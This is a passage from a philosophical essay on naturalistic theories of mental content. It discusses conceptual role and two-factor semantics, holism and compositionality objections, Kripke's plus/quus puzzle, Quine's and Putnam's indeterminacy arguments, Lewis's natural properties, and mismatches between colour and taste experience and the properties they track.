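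In *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, Harman (1987) repairs the theory by allowing "long-arm" roles, which extend beyond the body. When people use WATER, they see, drink and swim in H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so the two concepts have different long-arm roles.

Block objects that this works only if Harman keeps adding to the roles. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". The astronaut is now seeing and touching XYZ, so the message should be true if present contact is what counts. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and says this is because the role depends on what the astronaut normally deals with. Many people can think about elms without knowing anything that distinguishes them from beeches. Harman says the role of their concept includes its role in the minds of experts. People can also think about Aristotle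 after overhearing one confused conversation, which seems to require a role that goes back more than two thousand years. Block suspects that describing the part of the role outside the body just amounts to giving an ordinary theory of reference.

His own repair is a two-factor theory. One factor is short-arm role, which Block calls "narrow" content because it depends only on what is inside the person. The other is reference, which some separate theory explains, perhaps one that appeals to causes. Aydede describes the resulting content as an ordered pair of a reference and a role. The pair can handle both kinds of example:

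| Pair of concepts | Same short-arm role? | Same reference? |
|---|---|---|
| WATER on Earth and WATER on Twin Earth | Yes | No |
| HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS in one person | No | Yes |
| "I" in Block's thoughts and "I" in his duplicate's | Yes | No |
| "I" and NED BLOCK in Block's thoughts | No | Yes |

### What holds the two factors together

If role and reference are separate, it is unclear why they should match. The theory so far allows a concept to refer to the number four while having the role of WATER, so that people drink what they apply it to.

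Block answers that a concept's role determines how its reference gets fixed, though not the reference itself. He uses an example of Saul Kripke's. Suppose Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did, and was really an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people would conclude that Moses didn't do those things, not that there was no Moses. According to Block, this shows that people use a name for whoever has the right causal connection to it, even if their beliefs about that person are false. If people used names differently, a different theory of reference would be true. Likewise, the way people use WATER makes it refer to whatever liquid they have the right connection with, which is H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other.

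This would explain why WATER refers to a liquid rather than a number. But it relies on judgements about what to say if Moses sold figs, and these involve other concepts, such as PERSON and CAUSE. If short-arm roles don't fix what those concepts refer to, it is hard to see how the judgements could determine which connection matters for MOSES.

Chalmers tries to avoid this difficulty by dividing concepts into two tiers. A fairly small group of basic concepts, perhaps including those of colour, space and time, get at least some of their content in another way, for example from perception. Other concepts get theirs from how a person would apply them to situations described in basic terms. An ideal reasoner who had the concept WATER could conclude from a full enough description of Earth that water is H2O, and from a similar description of Twin Earth that water is XYZ. Because the basic concepts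 are already about the world, the inferences that connect WATER to them can make WATER about the world too.

The proposal is more plausible than trying to get reference from inner relations alone, which would also have to deal with the possibility of permuting what all the concepts refer to. But it makes the functional-role theory depend on another theory to explain the basic concepts, and Chalmers is unsure what to say about them. Real people also can't take in a description of a whole planet, so Chalmers hopes that simpler inferences, some of them open to exceptions, are enough to determine when a concept applies.

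### One disagreement about water

Suppose Maya believes that water expands when it freezes, and Tom believes that it shrinks, as most liquids do. They otherwise agree as far as this difference allows. Maya is ready to infer, from the thought that a bottle is full of water, that the bottle may crack in the freezer, but Tom isn't. If every inference counts towards a concept's role, WATER has different roles in Maya and Tom, so it has different contents.

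This difference spreads to other concepts. When Maya and Tom think there is ice on the road, they both infer that there is frozen water on it. But since their concepts of water differ, their concepts of ice must differ too, and so must their concepts of rain, rivers and thirst. They don't even share the belief that rain is wet. They also don't disagree about freezing, because the thought Maya accepts is not the one Tom rejects. If Tom changes his mind after his pipes freeze and burst, he comes to accept a different thought from the one he rejected before.

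This is the holism objection. Fodor and Lepore explain why functional-role theorists might have to count every inference. On the theory, at least some of a concept's inferences determine its content. If there is no principled difference between these inferences and the rest, it is hard to avoid including them all. They admit that this is a slippery slope argument, and that such arguments can lead from true premises to false conclusions. The lack of a clear boundary doesn't prove that Maya's belief about freezing helps determine what WATER means, but a functional-role theorist still has to explain which inferences determine content.

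Some theorists, such as Rapaport in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defend the view that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. One problem with this view is that it threatens ordinary explanations of behaviour. As Aydede points out, people explain what others do using generalisations, such as that people who believe something is a dog tend to believe it is an animal. If no two people have the same concept of a dog, no such generalisation covers more than one person.

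Tracking theories don't have this problem, because two people with very different beliefs can still track the same thing. Wallis (2012), in *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, mentions Fodor's example of Aristotle, who was thinking about the stars even though he believed they moved around the Earth on glassy spheres.

### Privileged inferences and similar concepts

The most direct reply is that only some inferences help determine a concept's content. On this view, anyone with the concept BACHELOR must be ready to infer that a bachelor is unmarried, but needn't infer that he is untidy. Maya's inference about freezing is presumably like the one about untidiness, so she and Tom can share the concept WATER.

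W. V. Quine's attack on analytic truth makes this distinction hard to draw. An analytic truth is supposed to be true because of what its words mean, whatever the world is like. Quine argued that people might give up any statement in the light of new evidence, so none is true because of its meaning alone. If the privileged inferences are the ones that are valid because of what their words mean, using them to explain meaning would also be circular.

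Paul Boghossian and others have replied that Quine's conclusion is too strong. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same, swapping one for the other turns "All bachelors are unmarried men" into "All unmarried men are unmarried men", which is a truth of logic. So anyone who holds that no statement is analytic must also hold that no two expressions mean the same. This is a reason to think that some inferences are privileged, but it doesn't help identify the privileged ones for WATER. "Water is a liquid" seems to leave out ice, and "water is drinkable" is false of the sea.

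Block raises a problem that would remain even if Quine were wrong. The traditional analytic truths about cats include that they are animals and that they are grown-up kittens. But dogs are animals too, and are grown-up puppies. If we look only at the pattern of inferences, without the words, nothing distinguishes CAT from DOG. Adding that no cat is a dog doesn't help, because no dog is a cat either. Counting only the traditional inferences therefore gives different concepts the same content, but counting too many means that nobody shares a concept.

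Chalmers thinks Quine's arguments fail, but agrees that a naturalistic theory must pick out the privileged inferences without mentioning meaning. Christopher Peacocke suggests that they are the ones people find compelling without basing them on other beliefs. Another suggestion is that they are the ones people would never give up. Both criteria fit AND well, but they are less reliable for other concepts, because someone might find a dogma about water just as compelling and be just as unwilling to give it up. Chalmers regards this as the most serious problem for his approach.

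Block instead suggested in 1986 that a scientific theory should replace the question of whether two people's concepts are the same with the question of how similar they are. Maya and Tom differ in a few inferences and share thousands, so their concepts are very similar, and that may be enough for them to understand each other. Block compared this to the move in decision theory from all-or-nothing belief to degrees of belief.

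It is hard to count the shared inferences. Maya and Tom both seem to infer that water will put out a fire, but this is the same inference only if they have the same concept of fire, and if every inference counts toward what a concept is, they don't. The *Conceptual Role Semantics* entry concludes that the appeal to similarity takes shared concepts for granted. That conclusion seems premature, because a theorist might first match the signals from people's eyes and skin without mentioning content, and then compare how each person's network of thoughts connects with those signals. Maya's and Tom's networks might be alike in this sense. But nobody's senses are quite like anyone else's, and a blind person can presumably share the concept WATER with someone who sees, so similar signals can't fully explain shared concepts.

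In his 1993 reply, Block uses the two-factor theory. He lets every inference count towards narrow content, and accepts that Maya and Tom differ in narrow content. But he argues that when we ask whether they disagree, we can ignore narrow content and consider only reference. They are both thinking about H2O, and one accepts that it expands when it freezes while the other denies this, so they disagree. When Tom changes his mind, he accepts what he used to deny. Block compares this with classifying bathtubs by size for one purpose and by price for another.

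This is a good answer to the puzzle about disagreement, and it also distinguishes Block's theory from Harman's. Block had thought the two theories were equivalent, but came to see that this is true only if neither counts every inference. A holistic theory with a single long-arm role has no separate component for reference, so it still implies that Maya and Tom don't disagree. The answer is less helpful for explaining behaviour, because Block needs narrow content to explain why Oedipus married Jocasta, and no two people share narrow content if every inference counts.

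### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore's other main objection is about how concepts combine. Someone who has the concepts BROWN and COW can think about brown cows without learning anything more, because the content of BROWN COW depends only on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. This feature, called compositionality, explains how people can understand endlessly many new thoughts, and why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

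Roles don't seem to combine in this way. If a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous, the role of the farmer's concept BROWN COW includes an inference to DANGEROUS. But the farmer needn't think that cows in general are dangerous, or that brown things are. The inference comes from the farmer's belief about brown cows, not from the concepts BROWN and COW. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if contents are compositional and roles are not, contents can't be roles.

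They apply the same argument to Hartry Field's theory, which defines roles by how probable a person takes each thought to be, given every other thought. For example, suppose two farmers both believe that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that 10 of the cows are brown. Farmer A thinks the brown cows are dangerous and all the other cows and brown things are harmless. Farmer B thinks the brown cows are harmless, but 10 white cows and 10 brown bears are dangerous.

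| Probability of being dangerous | Farmer A | Farmer B |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A brown thing | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A brown cow | 1 | 0 |

The farmers agree about cows and about brown things, so nothing in the first two rows could determine the third.

Block answers that the first two rows leave out most of what Field includes in a role. The role of the thought that a certain cow is dangerous includes its probability given that the cow is brown, which is 1 for Farmer A and 0 for Farmer B. The farmers' concepts of a cow therefore have different roles, and these differences determine the bottom row. More generally, if every inference counts, then COW's role includes the inference to "dangerous if brown", and the role of BROWN COW does depend on the roles of its parts. So Block thinks the argument about compositionality adds nothing to the argument about holism.

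Fodor and Lepore reply that this kind of move would make "Brown cows are dangerous" analytic, which they consider absurd. Block points out that narrow contents are not true or false by themselves, as the Feynman example showed, so they can't be true in virtue of meaning.

Block's answer shows that functional-role theories are consistent with compositionality, but it gives up most of what made compositionality useful. Compositionality was supposed to explain how someone who has never thought about brown cows can understand the phrase at once. On Block's account, COW's role already includes whatever the person would infer about brown cows, so the role can't explain where the new understanding comes from. Block concedes that explaining this would take a further theory of how people represent and combine meanings. AND does not require such a theory, because its rules apply to any P and Q, including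 thoughts nobody has joined before. The problem arises for concepts like COW and WATER, whose roles depend on what people happen to believe about the world.

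## Plus, rabbit, and what functional role leaves undecided

The rules for AND have to settle only four combinations of true and false, but the concept PLUS has to settle infinitely many sums, and people have worked out only finitely many. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used this gap to argue that no fact about a person makes it true that the person means addition. W. V. Quine had raised a similar problem about the word "rabbit", and Hilary Putnam had raised one about names and predicates in general. Each described a bizarre content that seems to fit the facts about a person just as well as the ordinary one.

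### Adding and quadding

Kripke's alternative to addition is a function he calls "quus", or quaddition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum they have done but gives 5 for this one. If so, they should answer 5 to go on using the word in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic lets the person consult every fact about their own mind and behaviour, so memory is not in question, and asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus. Kripke thought the suggestion was crazy, but also that some fact ought to rule it out.

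A functional-role theorist might cite a rule of reasoning, as they do for AND: adding one to y adds one to x plus y. Quus breaks this rule, since 56 quus 56 is 112 but 56 quus 57 is 5. However, the rule is supposed to cover all numbers, and the person has applied it only to small ones, so the sceptic can reply that by "all numbers" the person meant numbers below 57.

A person's dispositions are a better candidate. Someone who has never added 68 and 57 would still say 125 if asked, and functional roles consist largely of such dispositions. This disposition excludes quus as Kripke first defined it. But some numbers are too long for anyone to finish reading in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. People are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If Smith's dispositions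 determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer.

Simon Blackburn tried to solve the problem of huge numbers by idealising. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people are likewise disposed to give the sums of numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. A person with that brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that the actual person could beat him.

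To account for mistakes, Jared Warren proposes, roughly, that a person means addition if, when clear-headed, they almost always give the sum, and the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as the questions accumulate. Requiring a clear head excludes slips due to drink or exhaustion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meets these conditions might still mean a quus-like function and be answering wrongly. This objection seems to beg the question, because on Warren's view meaning addition consists in meeting these conditions.

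Smith is a harder case for Warren, since he may forget to carry even when he is wide awake. Henry Jackman's suggestion that meaning depends on all of a person's dispositions together helps. If Smith would count two piles of 19 pebbles, get 38 and withdraw his first answer, then his dispositions as a whole favour addition. But nobody can check the unreachable numbers with pebbles, so Jackman's suggestion does not rule out the sceptic's revised function.

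Kripke also objected that a person's disposition determines only what they will answer and leaves open what they should answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves any "should" beyond the fact that some answers are correct and others aren't.

### Rabbits and their parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions. An undetached rabbit part is any part, such as an ear or a foot, that is still attached to the animal. Such parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and nobody can point to a rabbit without pointing to some of them. We can likewise ask whether a person's concept RABBIT refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

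Counting doesn't settle whether RABBIT means rabbit or undetached rabbit part, even though one rabbit has many parts. Suppose someone sees an ear at one end of a bush and a foot at the other, and thinks SAME RABBIT. If RABBIT means undetached rabbit part, the thought looks false, since an ear is not a foot. But it is true if SAME means "belongs to the same animal as". A similar change to ONE lets ONE RABBIT apply when all the parts in view belong to a single animal. These changes in meaning don't alter how RABBIT, SAME and ONE affect one another, so their functional roles don't favour either reading.

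Causes don't obviously favour "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" either, because light reaches the eye from a rabbit by bouncing off its parts. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory would need a situation in which rabbits triggered RABBIT but undetached rabbit parts did not. It is hard to see how there could be one, since there can't be a rabbit without such parts.

### Swapping a dog and a cat

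Putnam showed how to make such compensating changes throughout a whole system of concepts. For example, a person might have two names and three predicates for describing a world that contains only a dog, a cat and a parrot. A swapped reading of these terms exchanges the dog and the cat wherever they occur in the ordinary reading.

| Concept | What it applies to, ordinary reading | What it applies to, swapped reading |
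|---|---|---|
| REX | The dog | The cat |
| TIBBLES | The cat | The dog |
| BARKS | The dog | The cat |
| HAS FUR | The dog and the cat | The cat and the dog |
| CHASES | The dog, in relation to the cat | The cat, in relation to the dog |

The animals themselves have not changed, and the cat still doesn't bark. On the swapped reading, BARKS simply doesn't mean "barks". Yet every thought keeps its truth value:

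| Thought | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| REX BARKS | True, because BARKS covers the dog | True, because BARKS covers the cat |
| TIBBLES BARKS | False, because BARKS doesn't cover the cat | False, because BARKS doesn't cover the dog |
| REX CHASES TIBBLES | True, because CHASES relates the dog to the cat | True, because CHASES relates the cat to the dog |
| WHATEVER BARKS HAS FUR | True, because HAS FUR covers the dog | True, because HAS FUR covers the cat |

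The reason is general. If s(a) is whatever replaces a thing a, and s(F) is the collection F after the replacements, then:

a is in F if and only if s(a) is in s(F)

Simple thoughts, and thoughts that combine them with AND, NOT or ALL, therefore keep their truth values. In *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Khlentzos (2025) borrows Tim Button's picture of someone shuffling the objects while the labels stay where they are. The objects can also be replaced with ones of a completely different kind. In Khlentzos's example, a small theory about three sprinters is still true when the names refer to the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and a predicate applies to the odd ones.

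Inferences need a little more care, because a valid inference must preserve truth in every possible world. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, treat a predicate's content as a rule that specifies what the predicate covers in each possible world. They swap two objects in one world and leave the other worlds unchanged. Each thought is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, so the same inferences are valid. For example, REX HAS FUR still follows from REX BARKS and WHATEVER BARKS HAS FUR.

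Mendelovici and Bourget use this result against short-arm functional-role theories. They assume that such a theory matches causal relations between thoughts with logical relations between their contents, so that one thought leads to another when the first thought's content entails the second's. Since the logical relations are the same on both readings, functional role can't determine which reading is correct. Many worlds contain huge numbers of objects, so repeated swaps produce readings that differ enormously from the ordinary one. In *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, a review of Mendelovici's book, Woodward (2019) describes the argument as proof of a "long-standing suspicion" about these theories.

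The swap argument does prove that logical relations can't fix what names and predicates refer to. Whether it refutes short-arm theories depends on whether roles contribute anything besides logical relations. Roles also include sensory signals, and the sight of a dog tends to trigger REX. But the dog itself is outside a short-arm role, so the theorist would still have to explain why the signal makes REX about the dog. Mendelovici and Bourget also consider a theory on which roles fix how probable one content makes another. They doubt there are enough objective probabilities for this. Even if there were, the swap would not change any probability that depends only on the worlds in which whole thoughts are true.

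David Lewis had already argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that functional role leaves the content of whole thoughts undecided too. So a theorist also can't avoid the problem by replying that only whole thoughts matter and that REX BARKS is true in the same worlds on both readings. Lewis accepted that an interpretation must make sense of a person's behaviour given their evidence. But two possible worlds could differ only in whether places the person never observes are pleasant or horrible, with the person's evidence and behaviour the same in both. If an interpreter swaps these worlds when assigning beliefs and desires, someone who seemed to want the unseen places to be pleasant now wants them to be horrible, and their behaviour makes as much sense as before. Lewis used a simplified model of belief and desire, but conjectured that a more realistic one would allow the same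 kind of swap.

### Natural properties

Lewis thought it obvious that people's thoughts have fairly definite contents, so he concluded that something besides functional role helps to fix them. He proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Being green is less so, and being "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards, is less natural still. When two interpretations fit a person's functional organisation equally well, the one with the more natural contents is correct. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because it uses one procedure for small numbers and another for large ones, so a person whose functional organisation fits both equally well means addition. People can still mean quus, but only if something they say or think makes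 addition fit badly.

This also deals with the swap. In a world with many dogs, the swapped BARKS would cover every barking animal except Rex, plus one cat, which is a very unnatural collection. Lewis can probably exclude rabbit parts too, because he thinks some objects make better candidates than others. His cat Bruce has a boundary where the kind of matter changes abruptly, unlike the cat-shaped chunk of assorted matter a few steps behind Bruce. A rabbit has a boundary like Bruce's, but an attached ear has no such boundary where it joins the head.

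Putnam argued that any such requirement is "just more theory". If people say that their words refer to natural things, a perverse interpreter can reinterpret that sentence along with all the others. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) answers that the interpretation must actually assign natural contents, not just make the sentence about natural things true. This seems right, and a causal theorist can give the same answer, since a causal theory requires that the dog cause REX, not that anyone believe it does.

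One objection to Lewis's proposal, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people know they mean addition without working out which functions are natural. This isn't decisive, because people also know that they have headaches without knowing what goes on in their brains. Boghossian's objection is more serious. Lewis introduced natural properties to explain similarity and laws of nature, and it is not obvious that the same notion applies to mathematical functions. The proposal also requires "anti-nominalism", van Fraassen's term in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997) for the view that classes are real and that some are natural and others arbitrary.

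Mendelovici and Bourget add that this is no longer a functional-role theory, and that it is unclear why thoughts should refer to natural kinds rather than other things. For Lewis, to have a content is just to be assigned it by the interpretation that scores best, and naturalness is part of the score. That would explain why contents tend to be natural, but not why a high score should make a brain state about anything.

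### Adding causes, or accepting the leftovers

In long-arm and two-factor theories, links with the world exclude the swapped reading of REX, at least when the person has met the dog. These links help less with RABBIT, because rabbits and their parts affect people together, and they don't help with PLUS, because numbers don't cause anything. Mendelovici and Bourget raise a different objection, that tracking sometimes gives a state the wrong content, as they think it does with colours.

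Some of the remaining indeterminacy may be harmless. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes judging a theory that assigns several contents to one state by the same standards as any other theory. It should account for the contents people ordinarily attribute, and the contents it assigns should allow for error, make sense of behaviour and correspond to what the state indicates. Bergman is defending teleosemantics, but the standards are useful here too.

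Reading RABBIT as "undetached rabbit part" accounts for error and explains action fairly well. Someone who mistakes a cat for a rabbit is wrong on either reading, and a hungry person has as much reason to chase rabbit parts as to chase rabbits. A version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers no one can reach will never lead to a different answer. The swapped reading of REX explains action much worse, because if REX refers to the cat, the thought that Rex is hungry doesn't explain why the owner feeds the dog.

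Accepting even the milder cases has a drawback, however. Experts disagree about the frog, but nobody seriously attributes thoughts about undetached rabbit parts to people who are watching a rabbit. Vague words also help less than Bergman once hoped, because Bergman now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon from the indeterminacy in teleosemantics.

Extreme indeterminacy would threaten reasoning. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, argues that permutation arguments can be extended to undermine the assumption that words keep the same reference from one moment to the next. Suppose someone infers from REX BARKS and REX HAS FUR that something with fur barks. If REX referred to the dog in one premise and to the parrot in the other, the inference would be worthless. Lewis, too, accepts only moderate indeterminacy, in which the rival interpretations have much in common.

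### Whether a felt difference settles it

Some philosophers think that consciousness can do what functional role and tracking can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, among others. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People think determinately about rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts, and about plus, not quus.
2. The physical facts don't determine this. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth still could not tell which of the two people were thinking about.
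3. Thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about undetached rabbit parts, and this difference determines what the thoughts are about.

Whether abstract thoughts have a distinctive feel of their own is controversial. Many people would report some difference between the two thoughts, but it might come from the accompanying words or images. Even a real difference in feeling would only distinguish RABBIT from UNDETACHED RABBIT PART, and their functional roles already do that, because only the second contains the concepts UNDETACHED and PART. The puzzle was what makes RABBIT about whole rabbits, and distinguishing the two concepts doesn't solve it.

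Defenders can say that the feeling is special because it presents rabbits to the thinker, but then they need to explain how a feeling does this. The difficulty is greatest for PLUS. Kripke considered and rejected the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is an experience with its own special quality. It is hard to see how the quality of an experience that lasts a few moments could settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

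The argument also conflicts with physicalism. If consciousness fixes content and the physical facts don't, then the physical facts can't fix consciousness. Two people could be alike in every physical respect and still differ in what they felt and thought. Adam Pautz, who himself favours a consciousness-based theory of intentionality, objects to the argument partly for this reason. Boghossian reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning consciousness. He argues from the unreachable numbers that if meanings are determinate, they don't supervene on facts of any other kind.

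A physicalist can reject the second premise. Even if the Martian couldn't work out what people are thinking about, the physical facts could still determine it, since one set of facts can determine another without anyone being able to deduce the second from the first. One could argue more cautiously that functional roles and tracking relations don't determine content, but that consciousness, which depends on other physical facts about the brain, does. This is compatible with physicalism, but its defenders would have to say which physical facts those are and why the sceptic couldn't give them a quus-like interpretation too.

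## Colours and tastes that do not match what is tracked

A functional-role theorist can add links with the world to exclude strange contents, but this helps only if the links pick out the right contents. Woodward points out that functional-role theories that add tracking then share the mismatch problem with tracking theories, which is that some states seem to represent something other than what they track. The usual example is colour.

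When someone sees a blue cup, their visual system responds to the cup's reflectance, which is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Many different reflectances look the same shade of blue, so a tracking theorist will probably say that the experience represents the cup as having one of a large group of reflectances. But the cup just looks blue, and nothing about its look seems to concern wavelengths. The theory therefore seems to assign the wrong content even though the light is good, the person's eyes are healthy and, unlike in the example of the cow in the dark, the person makes no mistake.

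### Unmixed blue and mixed purple

Purple looks like a mixture of red and blue, and orange like a mixture of red and yellow. Some shades of blue don't look like a mixture of anything. In *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, Pautz (2006) says that people experience exactly four such "unitary" hues, namely red, green, yellow and blue. Every other hue is "binary" and looks like a mixture of two of these four in some proportion. After a little practice, people agree closely about the proportions, and might describe a certain purple as 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. Nobody ordinarily sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue, although people may have seen them in a few experiments.

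The evidence for these claims includes many experiments on colour naming and hue cancellation. In hue cancellation, an observer adds green light to a reddish light until the result looks neither red nor green, and the amount needed measures how reddish the light was.

Mendelovici and Bourget argue that nothing in reflectances corresponds to the difference between unitary blue and binary purple. Purple surfaces tend to reflect light from both ends of the spectrum, but a surface can reflect a mixture of light without its colour looking like a mixture. Yellow surfaces, for example, usually reflect plenty of light that would look green on its own and plenty that would look red, yet yellow doesn't look like a mixture of green and red.

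Similarities between colours are also a problem. In *Experiences Are Representations*, Pautz compares the reflectances of purple-looking grapes, a blue-looking ball and a green-looking leaf. The ball looks much more like the grapes than like the leaf. But on any natural measure, its reflectance is no closer to that of the grapes than to that of the leaf, and may be closer to that of the leaf.

Researchers have had more success explaining the structure of colour experience by looking at the brain. The eye has three types of cone cell, each most sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. On the opponent-process theory, the visual system adds and subtracts the cones' signals to produce two channels, each of which can fire above or below its resting rate.

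| Red–green channel | Yellow–blue channel | Colour experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Above resting rate | At resting rate | Unitary red |
| Below resting rate | At resting rate | Unitary green |
| At resting rate | Above resting rate | Unitary yellow |
| At resting rate | Below resting rate | Unitary blue |
| Above resting rate | Below resting rate | Purple |
| Above resting rate | Above resting rate | Orange |

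If the red–green channel is at +0.6 and the yellow–blue channel is at −0.4, the theory predicts a purple that is 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue. It also explains why people don't see reddish green, since one channel can't be above and below its resting rate at once.

Pautz acknowledges that this version of the theory is too simple. Scientists worked out the channels' responses mainly from hue-cancellation experiments, so it isn't surprising that the channels fit what people report. Cells between the eye and the cortex do add and subtract cone signals, but their activity doesn't match the predicted curves, and cells in the visual cortex don't fall into two neat groups. The evidence about similarity is better, since Brouwer and Heeger found that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex.

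A tracking theorist could reply that reflectances have the right structure if we measure them appropriately. We could say that a surface has a certain property when it reflects light that would push the red–green channel above its resting rate, and define a similar property for each of the other three hues. Purple surfaces would then have two of these properties, and unitary blue surfaces only one. These are properties of surfaces, even though nobody would have a reason to define them without knowing about human vision. The reply weakens the claim that nothing in a surface corresponds to the difference between blue and purple. But it works only if some stage of vision responds to surfaces in this way, and it doesn't address the complaint that blue doesn't look like any kind of reflectance.

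### Sweet and bitter

The sweetener aspartame has stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. In a chapter of Brown's collection *Consciousness Inside and Out* (2014), Pautz notes that aspartame is sweet, whereas a stereoisomer that differs only in the orientation of two hydrogen atoms is extremely bitter. The chemists Bouayad-Gervais and Lubell (2013) confirm the contrast in *Examination of the Potential for Adaptive Chirality of the Nitrogen Chiral Center*, describing one form as sweet and another as bitter, though some of aspartame's other stereoisomers may have no taste. Several amino acids show the same pattern. According to *Structure-Dependent Activity of Plant-Derived Sweeteners*, natural tryptophan is bitter, but its mirror image is sweet.

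Very different substances can also taste alike. Bitter substances include urea, acids from hops, a compound in citrus fruit and even some sugars, and one survey listed 19 chemical families of them. If taste experiences represent the chemical properties they track, experiences of aspartame and its bitter stereoisomer should have very similar contents, and experiences of urea and hop acids very different ones. The opposite seems true, because the first two substances taste different and the other two both taste bitter.

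Here too, brain activity predicts how similar two chemicals smell better than their chemical structure does. Howard and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of people who were smelling chemicals they described as minty, woody or citrus-like. The chemicals in each group had very different structures but produced similar patterns of activity in a part of the brain that processes smells, so the patterns can't just reflect similarities between the molecules.

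The evidence about pain and loudness is less troublesome for tracking theories. Pautz reports that people's ratings of pain from heat roughly double between 47 and 50 °C. In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein reply that this does not make pain a worse guide to temperature, because anyone who knows the curve can work out the temperature from the rating. Similarly, a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks can still be accurate. They add that the smell region in Howard's study seems to store learned patterns, such as the smell of chicken. The region's lack of a simple chemical counterpart may be no more surprising than the lack of a simple physical counterpart for cells that respond to faces.

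This is a good answer for pain and loudness, where the experience and its cause at least increase together. It is less convincing for taste, because molecules that are very similar by ordinary chemical standards can taste very different. A tracking theorist could again choose a different standard, such as how molecules fit the receptors on the tongue. Aspartame and its stereoisomer are very different by that standard, just as left and right gloves differ in how they fit the same hand.

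A theory based on biological function could instead say that bitterness represents harmfulness and sweetness represents nourishment. Pautz observes that bitter substances tend to be bad for people, so the body has little need to distinguish them. On this view, the tastes of urea and hop acids would have similar contents, and the sweetness of aspartame would be an error, since the small amounts people use provide almost no nourishment. *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* argues that Pautz's objection affects only theories on which a state's content depends on what causes it, not those on which it depends on how an animal uses the state. But harmfulness alone can't distinguish the many tastes and smells of harmful things. Bitterness also doesn't obviously seem to be harmfulness, since someone can enjoy bitter beer without feeling that the taste is a false alarm.

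### What seeing blue allows people to infer

Mendelovici has a further argument that doesn't rely on similarities. Someone who sees that a cup is a particular shade, which Mendelovici and Bourget call "blue421", can't infer from the experience that the cup reflects certain proportions of light, or that it has a disposition to cause certain mental states. Nor does the person act as if the cup had such properties. People match blue cups with blue saucers without needing to know anything about wavelengths. Since people don't reason or act as if their colour states represented what those states track, Mendelovici concludes that the states probably don't represent it.

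This argument is doubtful because the concept WATER would fail the same test. Someone can think about water without being able to infer that it contains hydrogen, yet most philosophers agree that the thought is about H2O. What a state lets a person infer depends partly on how it presents its object. A tracking theorist can therefore say that colour experience represents reflectances under a special mode of presentation, just as the concepts HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS present Venus in different ways.

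Mendelovici and Bourget object that the modes of presentation would then explain everything about content as people ordinarily understand it, and the tracked property would explain nothing. This seems too strong, because the reflectance helps to explain why seeing colours is useful, for example in finding ripe fruit again the next day. But if a mode of presentation explains why the cup looks blue, a naturalistic theory must explain the mode too, and tracking a reflectance doesn't do that. The tracking theorist would need something else, perhaps functional role.

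Michael Tye instead appeals to non-conceptual content, which a state can have even if the person has no concept of what it represents. This appeal is plausible for colour, because people can see thousands of shades they have no concepts for. It might also explain why nobody can reason from blue421 to a fact about wavelengths, since reasoning requires concepts. But as Mendelovici and Bourget say, it is unclear how lacking a concept could make a complicated physical property look like simple blue.

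### Neander's "kolors"

Karen Neander, whose theory gives the frog's state the content "small, dark, moving thing", developed a more general account of perception in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). It adds similarities among inner states to the function of responding to things. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, summarise it in three rules, which we can call the similarity rule, the response rule and the distance rule:

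- **Similarity rule:** Suppose a system has the function of producing states in response to outside things so that the similarities among the states mirror the similarities among the things. Each state then represents the thing in the corresponding position.
- **Response rule:** If the similarity rule doesn't apply, a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to, as in the frog.
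- **Distance rule:** If several links in a causal chain qualify, the state represents the most distant one.

For example, a visual system might have one state for each angle at which a line can tilt, with similar states for similar angles. By the similarity rule, the state halfway between those for 20 and 30 degrees represents 25 degrees, even if no ancestor ever saw a line at exactly that angle.

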